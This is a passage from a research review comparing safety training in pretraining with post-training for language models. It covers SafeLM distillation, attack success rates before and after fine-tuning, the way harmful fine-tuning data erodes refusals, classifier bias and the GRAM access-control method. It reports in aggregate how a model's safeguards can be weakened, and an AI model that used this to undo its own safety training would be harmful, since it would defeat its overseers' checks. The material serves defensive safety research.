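Average scores on seven tests of general ability fell by two to four percentage points. The model with good documents throughout had its largest drops on ARC-Easy (from 85% to 74%) and PIQA, a test of physical common sense (from 66% to 55%).

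### A small safe model as the teacher

In *Can Native Safety Travel?*, Shang and colleagues used a safety-pretrained model, the base version of SafeLM, to supervise the later training of standard models that had never seen SafeLM's data. They trained these models by distillation, in which a student model learns to imitate a teacher model's predictions.

The student gets the opening of a text from SafeLM's rephrased, refusal or moral data and writes up to 256 tokens of its own. SafeLM then reads what the student wrote and, at each position, gives its own probabilities for the next token. The loss measures how far apart the two models are:

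$$L = \sum_l \sum_v p_l(v) \log \frac{p_l(v)}{q_l(v)}$$

Here $p_l(v)$ is the student's probability for token $v$ at position $l$, and $q_l(v)$ is SafeLM's. Take the sentence about the colleague who claims credit for someone else's work, which continues "so I will". Suppose that the student gives "make" 60% and "ask" 40%, while SafeLM gives them 10% and 90%. The loss at this position is

$$0.6 \log \frac{0.6}{0.1} + 0.4 \log \frac{0.4}{0.9} \approx 0.75$$

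If the student's probabilities change to 20% and 80%, the loss falls to about 0.04. The loss is largest when the student gives a high probability to words that are very unlikely under SafeLM, so it mainly discourages the student from generating text that SafeLM rarely would.

This loss makes up 70% of the total. The other 30% comes from ordinary fine-tuning on SafeLM's post-training data, which keeps the student useful as an assistant. Shang and colleagues compared the result with several alternatives. The student was SmolLM2, and the rates are averages over four sets of harmful requests before and after training on school mathematics:

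| How the model learned safety | ASR before mathematics | ASR after mathematics | Average on four ability tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeLM, with safety data in pretraining | 0.2% | 0.8% | 27.4% |
| Safety post-training only | 2.6% | 14.2% | 48.0% |
| SafeLM supervises the student's own text | 0.2% | 5.2% | 48.2% |
| SafeLM supervises text that SafeLM wrote | 0.3% | 15.5% | 46.5% |
| A post-trained model supervises the student's own text | 1.8% | 15.8% | 48.1% |

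Training on mathematics raised the student's attack success rate (ASR) by 5.00 points when SafeLM had supervised its own text, compared with 11.58 points after safety post-training alone. The student also kept its general ability, despite having a weak teacher.

The last two rows show that neither factor was enough alone. A model that had learned safety in post-training supervised the student in the same way, but the refusals it passed on didn't last. Refusals learned from SafeLM didn't last either when SafeLM had written the text.

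Shang and colleagues attribute the second failure to the situations the student sees in training. SafeLM rarely writes "so I will make him pay", so a student trained on SafeLM's text gets no practice at continuing from such an opening. When the student writes the opening itself, SafeLM can correct the next word. To check this, the team looked at harmful words in SmolLM2's continuations of harmful prompts. Supervising the student's own text made these words much less likely, almost as unlikely as in SafeLM, while safety post-training barely changed their likelihood.

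The two versions also used different losses, which could explain part of the advantage. With SafeLM's text, the team swapped $p$ and $q$ in the formula. The swapped loss mostly penalises a student for missing things the teacher would write, and does less to discourage things the teacher would avoid.

The arrangement resembles the experiments of Burns and colleagues, since a weak model supervises a more capable one. But their teachers were worse than the student at the very task they taught, and the student surpassed them. SafeLM is weak in general and strong in the one thing it teaches, and no student became as robust as SafeLM. One can borrow their measure and ask how much of the distance between safety post-training and SafeLM the student covered after mathematics:

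$$\frac{14.16 - 5.16}{14.16 - 0.80} \approx 67\%$$

The same calculation gives about 40% for Llama-3.2-3B, whose ASR after mathematics fell from 18.7% to 11.6%, and 30% for Llama-3-8B, where it fell from 16.7% to 11.9%. The benefit was therefore smallest in the largest student, which is discouraging if the goal is to supervise a very large model with a small safe one. However, the Llama models also come from a different family and split text into tokens differently. To compare predictions, the software has to group tokens that cover the same stretch of text and combine the probabilities in each group. When the team skipped this step for Llama-3.2-3B, its ASR reached 23.6%, worse than with ordinary safety training. Even with this step, the difference in tokens may still reduce the benefit.

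The 1.7-billion-parameter student's safety also had limited durability. When a tenth of the later fine-tuning data was harmful, the student complied with 51.0% of the harmful questions in a separate test, compared with 57.4% for the model with safety post-training only. When a fifth or more of the data was harmful, the two were about equally unsafe, while SafeLM itself remained much safer.

The same procedure worked for a model that reads images. A 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen complied with no harmful requests after ordinary safety training, but it complied with 33.3% of them after fine-tuning on science questions. With SafeLM's supervision, it complied with 8.8% after the same fine-tuning.

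The team also transferred a lack of knowledge from one of O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models, the teacher, to a standard 7-billion-parameter student. The student's accuracy on questions about dangerous biology rose only from 31.3% to 32.0% after training on mathematics. With a standard unlearning method, which tries to erase the knowledge after pretraining, accuracy started lower, at 28.1%, but rose to 36.3%.

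These results partly support the elicitation claim and partly weaken it. They suggest that SafeLM's pretraining gave it something more durable than refusals from post-training, since a post-trained teacher couldn't pass the same thing on. But the students acquired much of that durability after their own pretraining had finished. A developer who wants lasting refusals may therefore need only one safety-pretrained model to use as a teacher, rather than having to safety-pretrain each new model. The study's reliance on a single teacher is a serious limitation.

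### Labels in pretraining are weak supervision too

Safety pretraining still needs labels, but it needs them at an earlier stage, where nobody can check them by hand. Small models produced both SafeLM's labels and Li and colleagues' verdicts, which amounts to weak supervision over billions of tokens. Most of the pages flagged for SafeLM were false alarms.

Weak labellers also differ in what they flag as harmful. In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025) ran three common toxicity classifiers on sentences from the web that mention a named person. Perspective API flagged 459 sentences, profanity-check flagged 2,155 and a FastText classifier flagged 2,649. Most of the sentences Perspective API flagged were also flagged by the other two, but profanity-check flagged only 35.8% of the sentences that FastText did. A model trained on profanity-check's tags would therefore learn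 a rather different idea of harm from one trained on FastText's.

The errors also differed by gender. All three classifiers and both word lists in the study removed mentions of women at least as often as mentions of men from the same background, and usually more often. C4's word list, for example, removed 4.2% of mentions of Western women and 2.3% of mentions of Western men. Stranisci and Hardmeier looked only at people with Wikidata entries and did not train models on the results, so the study shows how the labels differ but not what a model would learn from them. They also surveyed 55 technical reports on language models and found that recent ones tend to describe their filters only vaguely, which makes it hard for others to know what kind of supervision a released model had.

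Noisy labels in pretraining might not matter much if strong models can learn more than their weak labels contain, as GPT-4 did in experiments by Burns and colleagues. The evidence so far is limited, and Li and colleagues' models only matched the guard model that had labelled their training text.

Missing labels are another form of weak supervision, which Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) tested directly in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*. Their method, GRAM, adds a small module to the network for each sensitive subject, such as virology or cybersecurity. A training text labeled "virology" always updates the virology module but only sometimes updates the shared part of the network. The developer can later switch off the module, which removes most of the virology knowledge.

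To measure how much knowledge of the forbidden subject remained, Roland and colleagues calculated what share of its training a standard model would need to predict text on that subject equally well. A lower figure means better removal. When half of the training text had no labels, the figure was 85% for filtering and 60% for GRAM. Filtering fails here because the unlabelled virology papers stay in the corpus. With GRAM, the virology module has already specialised before it is trained on those papers, and they think it therefore absorbs most of the knowledge in them, though they have not confirmed this.

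So at least one pretraining method tolerates incomplete labels fairly well. But GRAM controls what a model knows, and the experiment didn't test the model's willingness to help with harm. Roland and colleagues also say they don't know whether later instruction training would strengthen or weaken the separation, so the experiment can't show whether such a model would need fewer labels afterwards.

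### The comparisons side by side

The studies that set safety work in pretraining against safety work done later differ in almost every respect. In the table, "shared" means that both sides received the same later safety training, and each result gives the pretraining side first:

| Study and comparison | Model size | Safety data, pretraining side | Safety data, later side | Decoding | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
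| Korbak and colleagues: tags from the start or for the last 10% | 124 million | 3.3 billion tagged tokens | About 0.3 billion tagged tokens | Sampling after a "good" token | Personal information: 0.0013 against 0.0023 |
| Maini and colleagues: curated or ordinary corpus | 1.7 billion | Rewritten text (over 100 billion tokens in SafeWeb alone), plus shared | Shared only | Ordinary | ASR after mathematics: 20.0% against 38.8% |
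| Maini and colleagues: tags in pretraining or in fine-tuning | 1.7 billion | As above, plus tags | Shared, plus tags | SafeBeam for the first, not stated for the second | ASR after mathematics: about 8% against 30% |
| Sam and colleagues: safety data from 0%, 20% or 60%, or not at all | 1.7 billion | In the mixture for 240 to 600 billion tokens, plus shared | Shared only | Ordinary sampling | Safest after mathematics: start at about 20% |
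| Li and colleagues: verdicts in both phases or only in post-training | 1.7 billion | 100 billion tokens with verdicts, plus shared | Shared only | The model writes its own verdicts | ASR under prefilling: 7.5% against 17.7% |
| Tice and colleagues: good documents or ordinary text | 6.9 billion | 5.5 billion tokens of documents, plus shared | Shared only (about 110,000 safety conversations and 27,000 preference pairs) | Choice between two answers | Bad choices: 13.2% against 34.9% |
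| Shang and colleagues: SafeLM or SmolLM2 | 1.7 billion | SafeLM's corpus, plus shared | Shared only | Most probable token | ASR after mathematics: 0.8% against 14.2% |
| O'Brien and colleagues: filtering or circuit breaking | 6.9 billion | None added, 8% to 9% of text removed | Post-training on the forbidden subject | Test questions | Filtering withstood over ten times more retraining |
| Roland and colleagues: GRAM or unlearning | 0.8 billion | Labelled text on four subjects | The same text | None (prediction loss) | Fine-tuning mostly reversed the unlearning, but not GRAM |

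In the first seven rows, the pretraining side had far more safety data. Korbak and colleagues' early tags covered ten times as many tokens as the late ones. Tice and colleagues' fine-tuning conversations average at most about 1,000 tokens, so their 110,000 safety conversations come to roughly 110 million tokens, and the good documents to roughly 50 times as many. (The main text gives 150,000 safety conversations, but the three safety datasets it lists add up to 110,000.) *LoX* found that tripling the later examples halved the ASR after fine-tuning, so differences of this size could produce large effects even if the stage of training made no difference. SmolLM2's much longer pretraining also confounds its comparison with SafeLM.

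A defender of safety pretraining could reply that comparing equal amounts of safety data removes its main advantage, since pretraining has room for billions of tokens of such data and post-training usually doesn't. That is a fair argument about how much data each stage can hold, but it is a different claim from saying that behaviour learned early is easier to bring out and harder to lose. Results from Tice and colleagues also weaken the argument, because 500 million tokens of documents added at the very end of training did almost as well as 5.5 billion spread throughout.

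The last two rows don't have this problem, since filtering adds no safety data and GRAM and unlearning used the same text. Both results favour acting during pretraining, but they concern knowledge, where filtering already had the strongest evidence. For behaviour, the best control is Shang and colleagues' comparison of two students, one that learned from SafeLM and one that learned from a post-trained model. Both received about the same amount of safety data, on the same kinds of prompts and by the same method, so only the teacher's training differed. The SafeLM student ended up at 5.2% and the other at 15.8%.

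Even with equal amounts of data, the format would differ. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) compares synthetic documents with question-and-answer pairs of similar content, both written to encourage concern for animals. The documents were longer and took forms such as institutional reports, so the paper includes the caveat that it compares whole training pipelines. The same caveat applies to comparing refusals in web pages with refusals in chats.

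The *LoX* figures allow a rough estimate of how many later safety labels safety pretraining might replace. Going from 22,500 to 65,600 safety examples cut the ASR after fine-tuning by about half. Maini and colleagues' curated corpus also cut it by about half when both models used ordinary decoding. The models, tests and training differ, so this is only a guess, but if the two effects are comparable, rewriting over 100 billion tokens of web text added about as much durability as 43,000 extra safety examples would have.
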